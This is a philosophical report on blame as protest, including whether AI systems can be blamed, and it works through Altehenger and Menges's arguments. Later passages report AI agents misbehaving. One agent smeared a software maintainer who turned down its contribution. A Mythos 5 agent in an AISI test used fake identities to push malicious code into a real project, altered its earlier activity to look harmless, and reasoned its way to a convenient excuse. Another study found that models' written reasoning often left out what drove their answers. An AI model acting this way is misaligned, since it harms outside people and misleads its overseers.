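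Hieronymi also refined her earlier view. She had called resentment a protest, and she now says that it *functions* as a protest in social life. A parent's pride in a teenager's achievements builds the child's confidence, but the parent doesn't feel proud in order to build it. Similarly, Hieronymi doesn't resent the man in order to protest. If she decided that a protest would do more harm than good, she would have a reason not to protest, but she would resent him as much as before. This seems right, and it brings her closer to Chislenko than she was in 2001. If the reasons for protesting and the reasons for resenting can differ in this way, an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other.

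Pereboom's practical case against anger is that it tends to make things worse and that people can train themselves out of it. Hieronymi replies that if people can change how angry they get, they can also change how badly they react to other people's anger. She also wonders whether anger provokes the bad reactions or whether clumsy accusation does. Someone who replaces her anger with calm condescension may get no better a reaction.

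### Whether angry protest gets in the way of dialogue

Many defenders of anger reject the bad things that critics say about it. For example, they deny that anger always includes a wish for revenge, and if critics say that it often does, they suggest teaching people to be angry without vengefulness. In *What Is Counterproductive about Angry Blame?*, Wang (2025) therefore begins with two good things that angry blame does. It protests, which can strengthen a victim's self-respect, and it starts moral dialogues, in which the two sides exchange reasons. Wang argues that it can't do both at once. Wang thinks this makes angry blame counterproductive in much the same way as an all-nighter that defeats its own purpose by exhausting a student before an exam.

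The argument depends on what it takes to treat someone as a peer in a moral dialogue. Suppose the driver knows everything the pedestrian knows and has equally good reasons for his view, but still denies that he did anything wrong. Wang says that if she treats him as a peer, she will immediately suspend her judgment and her anger. Otherwise she is only trying to teach or persuade him while pretending to have a conversation. But if her anger is her way of standing up for herself, she can't drop it whenever he disagrees, or she wasn't really protesting. So she can't protest in this way and also be ready to suspend her anger, as the dialogue requires.

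Research on anger gives some support to the second half of this argument. The psychologist Mark Alicke found that people who are blaming someone treat blame as the default and give too little weight to mitigating circumstances. Wang doesn't think this has to be irrational, and suggests that it is how angry protest seems to the person protesting.

The first half is less convincing. A physics teacher can have a real discussion with a student whose judgment she trusts less than her own. Wang answers that blame already sets the two people against each other over the very question they are discussing, so that anyone who treats the other as an inferior has given up on dialogue. But the pedestrian can be willing to change her mind if the driver gives her a good argument without being willing to suspend judgment just because he disagrees. He has an obvious interest in thinking himself innocent, and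 she can allow for that while listening to him. (She has an interest in thinking him guilty, of course, and ought to allow for that as well.)

Wang first suggests protesting without anger, as Pereboom recommends. It isn't clear that this would help, because any conflict between protest and dialogue seems to come from the protester's firmness, and calm people can be very firm. King didn't suspend his judgment that segregation was wrong each time a well-informed segregationist disagreed, and a protest movement whose members did so would not have lasted long. Wang thinks that someone can suspend judgment about a particular wrong and remain firm in standing up for herself. Perhaps she can, but she could hardly go on protesting against that wrong. Wang also suggests treating blame as a process with stages. The pedestrian might tell the driver what she thinks of him today and be ready to hear his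 side a few days later. This is sensible, but many angry people already do it, so it is hardly the radical change to blame that Wang calls for.

Even if Wang is right, the conflict arises only when the wrongdoer can take part in a dialogue. The driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter cannot exchange moral reasons with the pedestrian, so her anger doesn't spoil a conversation with him. That removes one reason for her not to be angry, but it doesn't give her a reason to blame him. If she wants only to deny that anyone may treat her like this, she can object to what he did, demand that he pay for the damage and try to keep him off the road. None of this requires her to decide what he was capable of. She needs Talbert's disputed claim about what the driver's conduct expressed only if she also wants to say that he deserves her resentment.

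## The case for blaming AI systems as protest

The pedestrian can object to what the driver did without deciding what he was capable of. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that it can make sense to blame an AI system even if the system can't understand the blame, partly because blame works as protest. So if the vehicle that hits her has no driver, she may be able to blame it rather than only object, even though resenting a car sounds like a mistake.

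Altehenger and Menges start from a proposal by the philosopher Christian List. A robotic floor cleaner brings no new kind of risk, but driverless cars and some medical systems make high-stakes decisions with little human control. List suggests holding such systems responsible by backing them with insurance or other assets, so that the system or its legal representatives can pay fines and compensation. Altehenger and Menges point out that people also blame wrongdoers, which List does not discuss.

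### An argument from what blame does

Their argument has two premises. The first is that our blaming practices serve several valuable functions. The second is that if these practices would still serve enough of those functions with a new type of target, we have a pro tanto reason to extend them to it, meaning a reason that others can outweigh.

Altehenger and Menges ask what good it would do to blame a machine. By a valuable function they mean only a good effect of blame, not a function in the biologist's sense that Macnamara uses.

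They don't adopt any particular theory of blame. Shouting at someone, silently resenting him and calmly unfriending him online all count.

Altehenger and Menges assume that the AI systems in question are agents in a minimal sense, which they take from List. Such an agent has states that represent how things are and states that function as goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. Altehenger and Menges think that many existing systems meet these conditions, which don't require consciousness, emotions or language. Toddlers, psychopaths and many animals meet them too. It is an open question whether any of these can be blameworthy, so Altehenger and Menges don't infer that a system is blameworthy just because it is an agent.

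### Punishing, correcting and conversing

Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution as a reason for blaming AI systems. They doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they don't see how blame could harm a machine. Most people find being blamed unpleasant, but present and near-future AI systems probably have no painful experiences, and there is little reason to think that blame would generally frustrate their goals.

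Altehenger and Menges are more hopeful about changing behaviour. A system might register complaints and alert a human supervisor, who could then adjust its priorities. Or it might train on a large collection of blaming responses and learn from new ones by itself. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also looked for ways to hold machines responsible, although he noted that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans. Altehenger and Menges think machines might even have some advantages over people, since a well-designed system wouldn't have weakness of will or respond to blame by blaming someone else.

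This function supports blame less than it seems to. Developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a low rating is closer to one of Smart's grades than to blame. If a calm report of the car's dangerous driving would correct it just as well as an angry one, the pedestrian has a reason to report the car but not yet to blame it.

Blame also starts conversations. If you blame a friend for a mean joke about you, she can explain herself, learn how you took it and ask you to forgive her. Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could have such a conversation with current AI systems, because even their designers often can't tell why a system reached one conclusion and not another. They added in a note that language models such as ChatGPT can't explain or justify how they reached their decisions either, and that it is unclear whether such models can ask for or receive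 forgiveness.

The journal accepted their paper in April 2023, and part of this remark is now out of date. Language models now give long and often sensible justifications when someone challenges them, but it is less clear that these describe what produced the behaviour. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Other Anthropic researchers asked an earlier Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but they found that it had estimated the total in one part of its network and worked out the last digit in another. Newer models have replaced both of these, but the studies are a reason not to assume that a fluent explanation describes how a model actually produced its answer.

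Altehenger and Menges respond to this problem by comparing AI systems to dead wrongdoers. American slaveholders and German Nazis can't explain themselves or ask for forgiveness, but discussing their wrongs helps the living to understand moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. Likewise, people who can't converse with a self-driving car can converse with one another about what it did. Such conversations can be useful, but the car is their topic rather than a participant, and a dangerous junction can also be the topic of a useful conversation.

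### A car that ranks speed above safety

Protest is better suited to Altehenger and Menges's argument. They imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. They think this ordering of goals is objectionable, which makes the behaviour that expresses it an appropriate target of protest. By protesting, pedestrians make clear to themselves and to those around them that their safety matters. It is irrelevant whether the car can understand the protest or change its behaviour in response.

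The car saves its customers time in much the same way that the driver in a hurry saved his own. Suppose the pedestrian's injuries are also the same. If her protest against the driver was partly meant for her neighbours, she has the same neighbours to persuade now. They may be harder to persuade this time, because people who would never say "these things happen" about a reckless man might say it about a machine. If nobody objects, people in the town may come to accept that pedestrians must keep out of the way of such cars.

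The comparison holds only if the car hit her because of how it ranked its goals. If rain on a camera hid her from it, the case is more like the one in which the driver's brakes failed. She can't tell which happened by looking at the car, which gives no sign like the driver's shrug. Altehenger and Menges mention a proposal to fit AI systems with something like a flight recorder, which would log how they reach decisions. The pedestrian needs some evidence of the car's priorities, but the car doesn't have to justify itself to her or even give a truthful account of its own reasoning. Engineers could supply that evidence by examining the log or by testing how the car behaves at other crossings.

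In a real case from 2026, the claim about the victim was more explicit. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that tried to contribute to a software library. Scott Shambaugh made the routine decision to turn it down. The agent then gathered public information about him and published a post portraying him as insecure, egotistical and afraid of competition. Hieronymi had to explain how a wrong makes a claim about its victim, but this post made several in plain words, and other people spread it. Shambaugh could correct the claims without blaming anyone. But if he or his colleagues also wanted to state publicly that nobody should treat a person like that for making an ordinary decision, they had an audience for the protest whether or not the agent could understand it.

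### How far Smith and Talbert support this

Altehenger and Menges rely on both Smith and Talbert for the idea that protest doesn't need the wrongdoer's reply. They quote the "and/or" clause of Smith's definition, which supports them up to a point, since it allows some blame to seek acknowledgment only from the community.

But the rest of Smith's account is less helpful to Altehenger and Menges. They want to show that blaming the car makes sense whether or not it is blameworthy. Smith's definition of blame includes a judgment of blameworthiness, so by her definition a pedestrian who has no view about whether the car is blameworthy isn't blaming it. Smith also finds an implicit demand for justification in all blame, which would be out of place here because Altehenger and Menges think current systems can't justify what they do. And the dead, as Macnamara points out, were responsible agents when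 they acted, whereas the car may never have been able to acknowledge anything.

Talbert's view supports the case better, because his Du Boisian protest needs no reply from anyone. It is partly meant for fellow sufferers, who could be other people injured by such cars, and they could hear the pedestrian.

However, Talbert also limits blame to those whose conduct expresses a judgment about how much the victim's interests count, which is why he excludes animals. Altehenger and Menges rely on him to explain who has to hear a protest, but they can't also rely on him to explain whom one can protest against unless the car's ordering of goals amounts to such a judgment.

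Altehenger and Menges's own examples have the same limitation. They mention a cruel dictator who will never learn that people are protesting against him, and the slaveholders and Nazis. All are human, and most presumably had the moral competence to understand a protest if it had reached them. So the examples show that people can protest against a wrongdoer who never hears them, but they don't show that people can protest against one who could never have understood. Altehenger and Menges come closer to showing this in a note about people with narcissistic personality disorder, who may find it nearly impossible to play a constructive part in a moral conversation. But they use that example to make the undisputed point that people can still talk *about* such a person.

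### Signals, and what else could send them

Altehenger and Menges take another function of blame from Shoemaker and Vargas, who think that blame signals a commitment to certain norms. Someone who angrily tells a colleague that his racist joke is unacceptable signals this commitment to the colleague, the bystanders and the victim, who learns that she has an ally. Because people often blame almost automatically, the signal is hard to fake, and others can learn something about the blamer's character from it. People can also send it when the wrongdoer isn't there, as when they gossip about him.

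So blame seems able to serve as a signal, as well as a protest, even when its target is a machine. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Many diners would want to show that they reject this and side with the people it keeps waiting. Altehenger and Menges expect such signals to matter more as machines take over work that people also do, because anyone who condemns how a self-driving car drives reveals something about how she would drive.

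How well blaming the robot signals her commitment to equality depends on how the other diners interpret it. If they think only a confused person would blame a robot, they may see it more as a sign that she misunderstands robots than as a sign of that commitment. Complaining loudly to the manager would send a clearer signal.

Altehenger and Menges add another function of blame, managing relationships, which they derive from Scanlon. They imagine that an AI system replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, and begins to neglect the staff plan to search the internet for deals. Its users stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame because the users have revised their attitudes to a system that fell short of a reasonable expectation. Smith would say that the users dropped it the way one drops an unreliable plumber, which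 on her view isn't blame. Even people who like Scanlon's theory may feel that it isn't needed to explain something as ordinary as replacing faulty software.

The diner's complaint to the manager raises a more general problem. An argument for blame based on its good effects is much weaker if something else would have the same effects. Menges himself had made this point against defenders of blame in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, where he argued that moral sadness can express what they think blame expresses. Edlich's account of objecting suggests another substitute. The pedestrian can sincerely declare, without blaming the car, that no vehicle may treat people on foot like this.

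Altehenger and Menges could reply that they claim only a pro tanto reason. Someone who wants to get to town has a reason to take the bus even if there is also a train. That is fair, but that reason doesn't matter much if the train is just as quick. To show that the pedestrian has a reason to prefer blame, they would have to say what blaming the car achieves that objecting to its conduct does not.

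### Making sense and being blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether it makes sense to blame AI systems from whether the systems are blameworthy, since either could be true without the other. They accept that blame is *fully* appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, because fully appropriate blame must be fitting and deserved as well as permissible. Similarly, they say it may sometimes be permissible to blame young children because of the good it does, even though the children aren't fully blameworthy.

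List sees no obstacle in principle to building a morally responsible AI system. If he is right, some future systems could be fully appropriate targets of blame. But Altehenger and Menges also consider what would follow if no AI system could ever be blameworthy. People usually think it wrong to blame the blameless because blame hurts, and it is unfair to hurt someone who doesn't deserve it. If blame can't hurt a machine, this objection doesn't apply, and the good effects of blaming it might be enough to justify doing so.

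Their assumption that blame doesn't hurt machines therefore removes both the retributive function of blame, which they didn't value anyway, and the main moral objection to blaming something that isn't blameworthy. If later systems turn out to have painful experiences, that objection will return, and anyone used to blaming machines freely will have to be more careful.

Apart from any unfairness, blaming the blameless is unfitting even if it is justified overall, as Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) grant in a companion paper, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They then argue that some AI systems are blameworthy in one sense, because their conduct can show a lack of good will. If that argument fails, the pedestrian's blame of the car may be useful, but it would not be fitting.

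### Storms and scapegoats

Suppose a storm drowns several fishermen, and the people of their town gather on the quay to curse it. They comfort the families, show one another that the men's lives mattered and start talking about how to make the harbour safer. Cursing the storm seems to serve some of the same functions as blaming the car. The argument's second premise applies to any type of target, so it appears to give the townspeople a pro tanto reason to extend blame to storms.

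Altehenger and Menges consider only minimal agents, which excludes storms because a storm represents nothing and pursues nothing. This restriction alone shows only that storms aren't their subject, but their account of protest supplies a reason for it. They object to how the car orders its goals, and a storm has no goals to order. The townspeople can grieve over what the storm did, and they can protest against a council that let the harbour wall crumble, but there is nothing in the storm itself for them to protest against.

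This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. The good effects of blaming the car now explain only why someone might bother to do it. On this version, the car is a suitable target and the storm is not because something about the car is objectionable. Altehenger and Menges say little in this paper about why the car's ordering of goals is objectionable in the way a person's would be, and not just dangerous, like the timing of a badly set traffic light.

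Requiring only minimal agency also makes many things open to blame. A wolf that attacks a hiker has goals and acts on them, and the hiker's friends could show solidarity by blaming it. Altehenger and Menges might accept that there is a reason to blame the wolf, but only a weak one. They do think that an owner can appropriately revise her relationship with a pet that harms her. But many people would say that the friends have no reason at all to blame a wolf, even if doing so would comfort the hiker.

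The scapegoat is harder to exclude, because a scapegoat can be a full moral agent. Suppose the pedestrian's neighbours blame the collision on an unpopular man who was nowhere near the crossing. As long as everyone believes he did it, blaming him signals their concern for road safety and affirms the pedestrian's standing just as well as blaming the driver would. Altehenger and Menges can say that the injustice of hurting an innocent man outweighs these benefits. They can add that their second premise is about extending a practice to new types of target. People are already among its targets, and the practice has a rule against blaming those who did nothing wrong.

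When the scapegoat is a machine, Altehenger and Menges can't appeal to the injustice of hurting it. Suppose a self-driving car brakes in good time, but a lorry rams it from behind and pushes it onto the crossing. Onlookers don't know this and blame the car. Their blame may also let the lorry driver escape notice, which Altehenger and Menges agree would count against blaming a machine. But what is still wrong with blaming the car if the lorry driver has already confessed to the police, so that blaming it spares nobody?

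Altehenger and Menges can answer that the car's priorities weren't objectionable, so the onlookers are protesting against something that didn't happen. This is surely right. But the practice that forbids blaming those who did nothing wrong also forbids blaming those who aren't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges are willing to relax the second rule for machines because, they say, it protects people from undeserved harm. If that were the only purpose of such rules, they could relax the first one too, and the onlookers could go on blaming the car that braked. The obvious reason to keep the first rule is that blame should be true to what its target did, whatever good the blame does. Someone who thinks that no machine is ever blameworthy can give the same reason for not blaming the car that put speed first.

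## Whether protest that cannot be heard is fitting or only useful

The rule that blame should be true to what its target did, whatever good the blame does, also applies to other attitudes, such as belief. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi (2005) gives the example of a butler who may have committed a crime. His desire for revenge is a reason to believe he is guilty. Now suppose that a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and that you are a terrible liar. Believing him guilty would save your life. That is an excellent reason to want to believe it, but it is not evidence that he did it, so philosophers call it the wrong kind of reason for a belief.

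Explaining why the mob's threat is the wrong kind of reason is harder than it looks. If a reason is anything that counts in favour of something, then the fact that believing the butler guilty would save your life is a reason to believe it. Hieronymi proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. The butler's grudge bears on whether he did it, which is the question you settle in believing him guilty, while the mob's threat bears only on whether the belief would be good to have.

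Resentment is like belief in that its benefits don't show that it is fitting. If a pedestrian's resentment of a self-driving car would reassure other people on foot, that is a reason to think it would be good for her to feel it, but not that the car merits it. So the benefits that Altehenger and Menges find in blaming machines can't show that any machine merits blame, and neither author claims that they do.

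Stephen Darwall, crediting Strawson, makes a similar point about holding people responsible. Even if it would be good for someone to have the authority to make a demand, that gives her no reason to think she has it. Miller (2014), in *“Freedom and Resentment” and Consequentialism*, replies that Darwall is quoting an imagined opponent in Strawson's lecture, and that Strawson himself thought it far from wrong to emphasise how well blame and punishment regulate behaviour. On Miller's reading, good results look like the wrong kind of reason to people who are involved with one another, but they may still help justify the practice as a whole. Lott (2015), in *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, also thinks Darwall's argument fails against theories that judge practices, rather than single acts, by their results.

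This is probably the best defence available to Altehenger and Menges, who want to extend a practice. But the usefulness of courts is no evidence that a particular defendant is guilty. Similarly, if a town started blaming cars because doing so made the roads safer, its residents would still have to ask whether a given car had done anything to merit blame.

Unlike resenting, speaking up is an action, and good results are an ordinary reason to act. If the pedestrian's protest gets the town a traffic light, she had a good reason to protest. It is less obvious that a protest can also be fitting or unfitting apart from its results. The best argument that it can comes from cases where the protest has no hope of good results.

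### Fighting back without hope

In *Futile Resistance as Protest*, Flanigan (2023) describes a woman who cannot prevent an attack because her attacker is too strong, but who could still punch him or scratch his face. Most people think she may do so, and that slave revolts and ghetto uprisings with no chance of success were also permissible. But the usual principles of self-defence seem to forbid such resistance. They require that a defensive act be able to avert the harm, and that it be necessary, which means roughly that nothing less harmful would avert it. A scratch that averts nothing meets neither condition, so it looks like gratuitous harm.

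In *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, Flanigan gives a milder example. Chet, a school bully, demands Loren's lunch money yet again, and Loren is tempted to kick him in the shin. The kick won't scare Chet off and will probably enrage him. Loren also doesn't think Chet deserves to be hurt, because he knows Chet has a troubled home. So neither deterrence nor desert can justify the kick, but it still seems permissible.

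Daniel Statman's solution is that even if the victim can't prevent the assault, she can defend her honour against an attacker who treats her as a mere object. Jeff McMahan prefers to say that she defends her dignity, and Helen Frowe that she defends her moral standing. On all three versions, the scratch is a successful act of defence.

Flanigan doubts that people may defend honour with violence, given its history of duels and honour killings. If honour were what a victim defended, a victim who had already lost hers would also have nothing to defend. Dignity and moral standing avoid this problem because nobody can lose them, but then it is unclear why anyone needs to defend them by force. Perhaps the victim is only affirming her standing, but people are not normally permitted to hurt others to affirm something.

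Defence must also be proportionate to the threat. Even grave insults don't usually justify violence, so if an attack on someone's honour is fairly minor, it can't justify the serious injuries that a rape victim may surely inflict. Statman therefore measures her response against the physical attack, but only when she can't prevent that attack, and he admits that this is odd. Frowe holds instead that the attack on her standing may be very serious in itself. Flanigan objects that its seriousness would then add to that of the physical attack in ordinary cases as well. For example, a beating that would put the victim in a wheelchair for a long time might come with an attack on the victim's status that is 40 per cent as bad. If neither alone would justify killing the attacker, but something as bad as both together would, Frowe has to say that the victim may kill him when that is the only way to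 stop him. Flanigan grants that this may be true, but sees no independent reason to believe it.

The most damaging objection, I think many readers will agree, concerns necessity.

If Loren only has to defend his standing, he could tell Chet that he doesn't recognise Chet's right to do this. That would hurt Chet less than a kick, so the kick would be unnecessary. The theory would then forbid the kick, which its supporters wanted to permit.

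### Saying no

Flanigan concludes that people who resist without hope are protesting rather than defending anything. Their protest expresses their rejection of a wrong, and it is justified when and because it is the fitting response. Frederick Douglass, while still a slave, fought a "slave breaker" named Covey who had treated him "like a brute" for six months. Douglass said he would resist "come what might". He won, and Covey never harmed him again, but Flanigan thinks Douglass's resistance was called for whether or not it succeeded.

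Flanigan compares protest with thanks. Someone who receives a kindness ought to say thank you as well as feel grateful, and after a great kindness the words may not be enough. Likewise, a fitting protest has to be adequate to the wrong, which sometimes requires an act. It must also be proportionate and directed at whoever is responsible. Victims don't have to protest, any more than people have to blame everyone who is blameworthy.

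This explains why Loren may do more than speak, but Flanigan also concludes from it that nonviolent resistance to the worst wrongs is usually a gracious response rather than, strictly speaking, the fitting one. That is hard to believe about King's march from Selma to Montgomery, which seems to have expressed protest as adequately as any punch.

The step from fitting to permissible also needs more support. A response can fit its object even though nobody ought to make it, as with the offensive joke that is still funny. Flanigan says only that a fitting response is permissible if all else is equal, and all else isn't equal when the response is a kick. This matters less to the pedestrian, who only wants to speak. She needs only the claim that protest has a standard other than its results, which the comparison with thanks makes plausible. Similarly, an apology from someone who did nothing wrong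 can be useful, because it ends a quarrel, without being fitting.

### What becomes of the threat

Most of these objections don't affect Hieronymi, who isn't trying to justify hurting anyone. But she describes resentment as a response to a threat, and calls it, "in a way", a fight response. If protest were a means of protecting the victim's standing, we would judge it by how well it protects that standing. A pedestrian whose standing was never in danger would then have nothing to protest.

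Flanigan makes a similar objection to Boxill, who thinks that futile protest can give victims evidence of their own self-respect. If that were essential to protest, people already sure of their self-respect would have no reason to protest. Nor would it make much sense to protest on behalf of others, since one person's protest isn't normally evidence of another's self-respect.

On Flanigan's account, protest can be fitting even when nobody's standing or self-respect is in danger. The driver acted as if the pedestrian's safety hardly counted, and the fitting response is to reject that. Hieronymi could accept this with little change to her view. She could keep the idea that a wrong makes a claim about its victim and drop the idea that the claim threatens the victim, which would bring her view close to Smith's.

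She shouldn't drop the claim as well. Flanigan's main examples are wrongs that are still going on, so it is obvious what the victim is rejecting. But the collision is over. If the pedestrian's protest is fitting simply because the driver wronged her, it will be just as fitting in forty years, even if he has apologised and made amends, because he will still have wronged her. Hieronymi can explain why the driver's apology matters, since it withdraws the claim. An account of protest against past wrongs needs something like this.

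### Whether a demand needs a hearer

In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Flanigan calls protest "a way of making an interpersonal demand". Some of the examples are demands that the wrongdoers were never likely to meet. The White Rose group distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942, and its members died for it. In 1943, people in the Warsaw ghetto fought back once it became clear that the Nazis planned to kill them all. Flanigan says a protest implies that the wrongdoer should change, but need not be an attempt to change him.

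The Nazis could at least understand what these people were telling them. In a note to the 2023 paper, Flanigan says that protest can be appropriate even if the wrongdoer refuses to listen, and that perhaps it matters only that he *could* listen. If he couldn't hear the message, Flanigan asks, "then what would be the point?" Shouting into the void may be cathartic or poetic, but Flanigan denies that it is fitting protest.

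This sounds like Macnamara's view that blame needs an addressee who can take it up. But the note sets aside theories in which the message is for the victim or society. Flanigan says elsewhere that a protester directs her protest at the responsible agent, "though not necessarily" addressing it to him. For example, a speaker at a rally can protest against a minister while addressing the crowd.

Whether the community can serve as the audience depends on what the protester demands. If the pedestrian demands that the driver admit his fault, nobody else can do it for him, just as the grandmother in Macnamara's example can't do what the mother asked of her children. But if the pedestrian demands that drivers stop for people on foot, every driver in town can comply, and everyone else can support her.

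The neighbours can't take the driver's place as the target of the pedestrian's protest, though. Flanigan notes that if the people who rioted in Detroit in 1967 had burned shops across the river in Windsor, Ontario, they would have imposed the costs on people who presumably weren't liable to bear them. Similarly, the pedestrian can tell her neighbours what the driver did, but she can protest against them only if they have done something wrong themselves, such as shrugging it off.

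### Four ways to get no reply

None of these philosophers compares the wrongdoer who won't answer, the one who can't grasp the charge, the one who is gone and the thing that was never a subject. The comparison and its conclusions are this report's own, but they rely on the philosophers' arguments.

The driver who understands but doesn't care could answer but won't. All the main arguments for protest apply to him. He is responsible for what he did, his conduct implied something false about the pedestrian, and both he and the neighbours can hear her say that it is false. Even Macnamara can agree that blaming him is apt.

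The driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter can hear the pedestrian's words, but he can't understand the charge. Macnamara's argument now counts against blaming him. Flanigan's does too if the driver isn't fully responsible, because Flanigan follows Strawson in treating protest as quarrelling with someone rather than managing him. Talbert's argument still holds if the driver can slight the pedestrian by judging that her safety was no reason to slow down. If he can't, she can object only to his conduct, as Edlich describes.

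The driver who dies that evening can't hear a protest, but he could understand the charge when he did the wrong. Flanigan leaves open whether one can express anything to a person one kills, and suggests that the message might instead go to a group that person belonged to. Protesting against the dead driver is a mistake if a protest must reach its target. But if it need only be directed at him, the pedestrian can still reject what his conduct implied and address the people who accept it. The protest can also still seek acknowledgment from the community, which Smith treats as a secondary aim. The pedestrian has lost any chance of an apology from the driver, which may make it hard to stop resenting him. Hieronymi raises the possibility that some victims can only stay angry and try to make their lives large enough that the anger doesn't consume them.

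Suppose an earth tremor releases the brakes of a parked railcar, which rolls down the line and hits the pedestrian at a level crossing. Flanigan uses a runaway railcar to show how defence differs from protest, since no one can quarrel with a railcar. Someone who throws a grenade to stop an attacker only wants to prevent harm, so she may take much the same attitude to him as she would to the railcar.

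The railcar won't reply to the pedestrian either, but it hasn't implied anything she could reject. According to Hieronymi, an event makes a claim only if its author can make moral statements with his actions, and anyone who resents a natural injury credits nature with moral sensibility. Talbert's argument doesn't apply to the railcar either, because the railcar made no judgment about her.

Cursing the railcar might still do some good, as cursing the storm did for the fishermen's town. But cursing any of the three drivers might do the same good, so these benefits can't explain why protest would be fitting against a driver but not against the railcar. Some of these benefits also depend on people thinking the protest is fitting. A friend's anger on the pedestrian's behalf comforts her because it seems to be about what the driver did. She would be less comforted if she learned that her friend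 had made himself angry to cheer her up.

If protest against the drivers was fitting, it was because of what their conduct expressed, not because they didn't reply. So even if protest doesn't need a reply from someone who is unwilling, unable or dead, it doesn't follow that protest against a railcar can be fitting. Similarly, a person can owe money to a creditor who refuses to take it, to a baby who doesn't know what money is, or to a dead man's estate. Although neither a baby nor a rock can ask for the money, that doesn't mean she can owe money to a rock.

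A self-driving car, unlike the railcar, has goals and ranks them. The pedestrian has something in the car itself to protest against only if that ranking expresses something about how much she counts.

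## Whether a machine's conduct can slight anyone

A falling rock or a runaway railcar can injure a pedestrian but can't slight her. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's conduct can slight anyone. Everyday talk doesn't settle this, because people say they blame machines even when they don't think the machines have wronged them.

In *Causal Blame*, Chislenko imagines three people discussing a car crash. A forensic expert blames the brakes. Her supervisor points out how late the driver started braking, and blames the driver. An office worker nearby angrily agrees. The expert is only naming a cause, and the supervisor may be doing the same, since drivers, like brakes, can cause crashes. The office worker's blame is harder to classify. She is angry, but perhaps with the expert over some earlier mistake, and she may not know herself whether she is only naming a cause.

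So neither the word "blame" nor an angry voice shows that someone is protesting. Chislenko thinks the two kinds of blame are easy to confuse because blaming a person for a wrong usually includes attending to her as a cause. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the speaker withdraw the blame. The expert would stop blaming the brakes if they turned out to be sound, and nobody's attitudes would matter to her. If the pedestrian is protesting what a car did to her, she would also have to stop on learning that its conduct had expressed nothing about her.

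### The maintainer and the fake accounts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, asked several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

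Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, although it behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

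Suppose the maintainer at first thinks the accounts belong to people, and resents them for trying to trick a stranger into approving an attack. Then AISI explains that a model was behind all the accounts. The maintainer might redirect the resentment to the model or to the people who ran it, or decide that the resentment was a mistake.

Mythos 5 may have an excuse, because in its reasoning it described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it really was mistaken, its conduct may reveal little about how much real people matter to it, as with Talbert's doctor who prescribes the wrong drug.

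In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this excuse. They replayed the incident in a simulation, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Even with 16 pieces of this evidence, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 replays.

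The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant could have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

These results weaken the excuse but don't remove it. The replays were simulations, and models sometimes suspect that they are in one. The reasoning a model writes down also may not drive its behaviour. But a sincere mistake about the maintainer doesn't seem to explain the attack, so it is worth asking what the attack expressed.

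### A taxi that wants only profit

Altehenger and colleagues compare Travis, a human taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal. Late at night, in a narrow lane, Travis sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. In the same situation, Tesber detects the man, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is too.

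Altehenger and colleagues use an account of caring from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to answer the natural objection that Travis really doesn't care about the man, whereas a machine "not caring" is only a metaphor. On this account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, for its own sake. Someone is blameworthy for an act if it is explained by her intrinsic desire for something bad, or by her lack of one for something good, such as not killing people.

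Whether Tesber has desires depends on what a desire is, so Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories:

- A desire may be a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring something about. Tesber has such a disposition toward profit.
- It may be a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. Designers and training can give a machine's states functions.
- Arpaly and Schroeder think that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. If a man's dancing improves because his partner's smiles reinforce the right steps, he wants her to smile. Many AI systems learn from rewards.
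- A desire may be a disposition to feel pleasure. Tesber may well lack this, but nobody has settled what feelings depend on.

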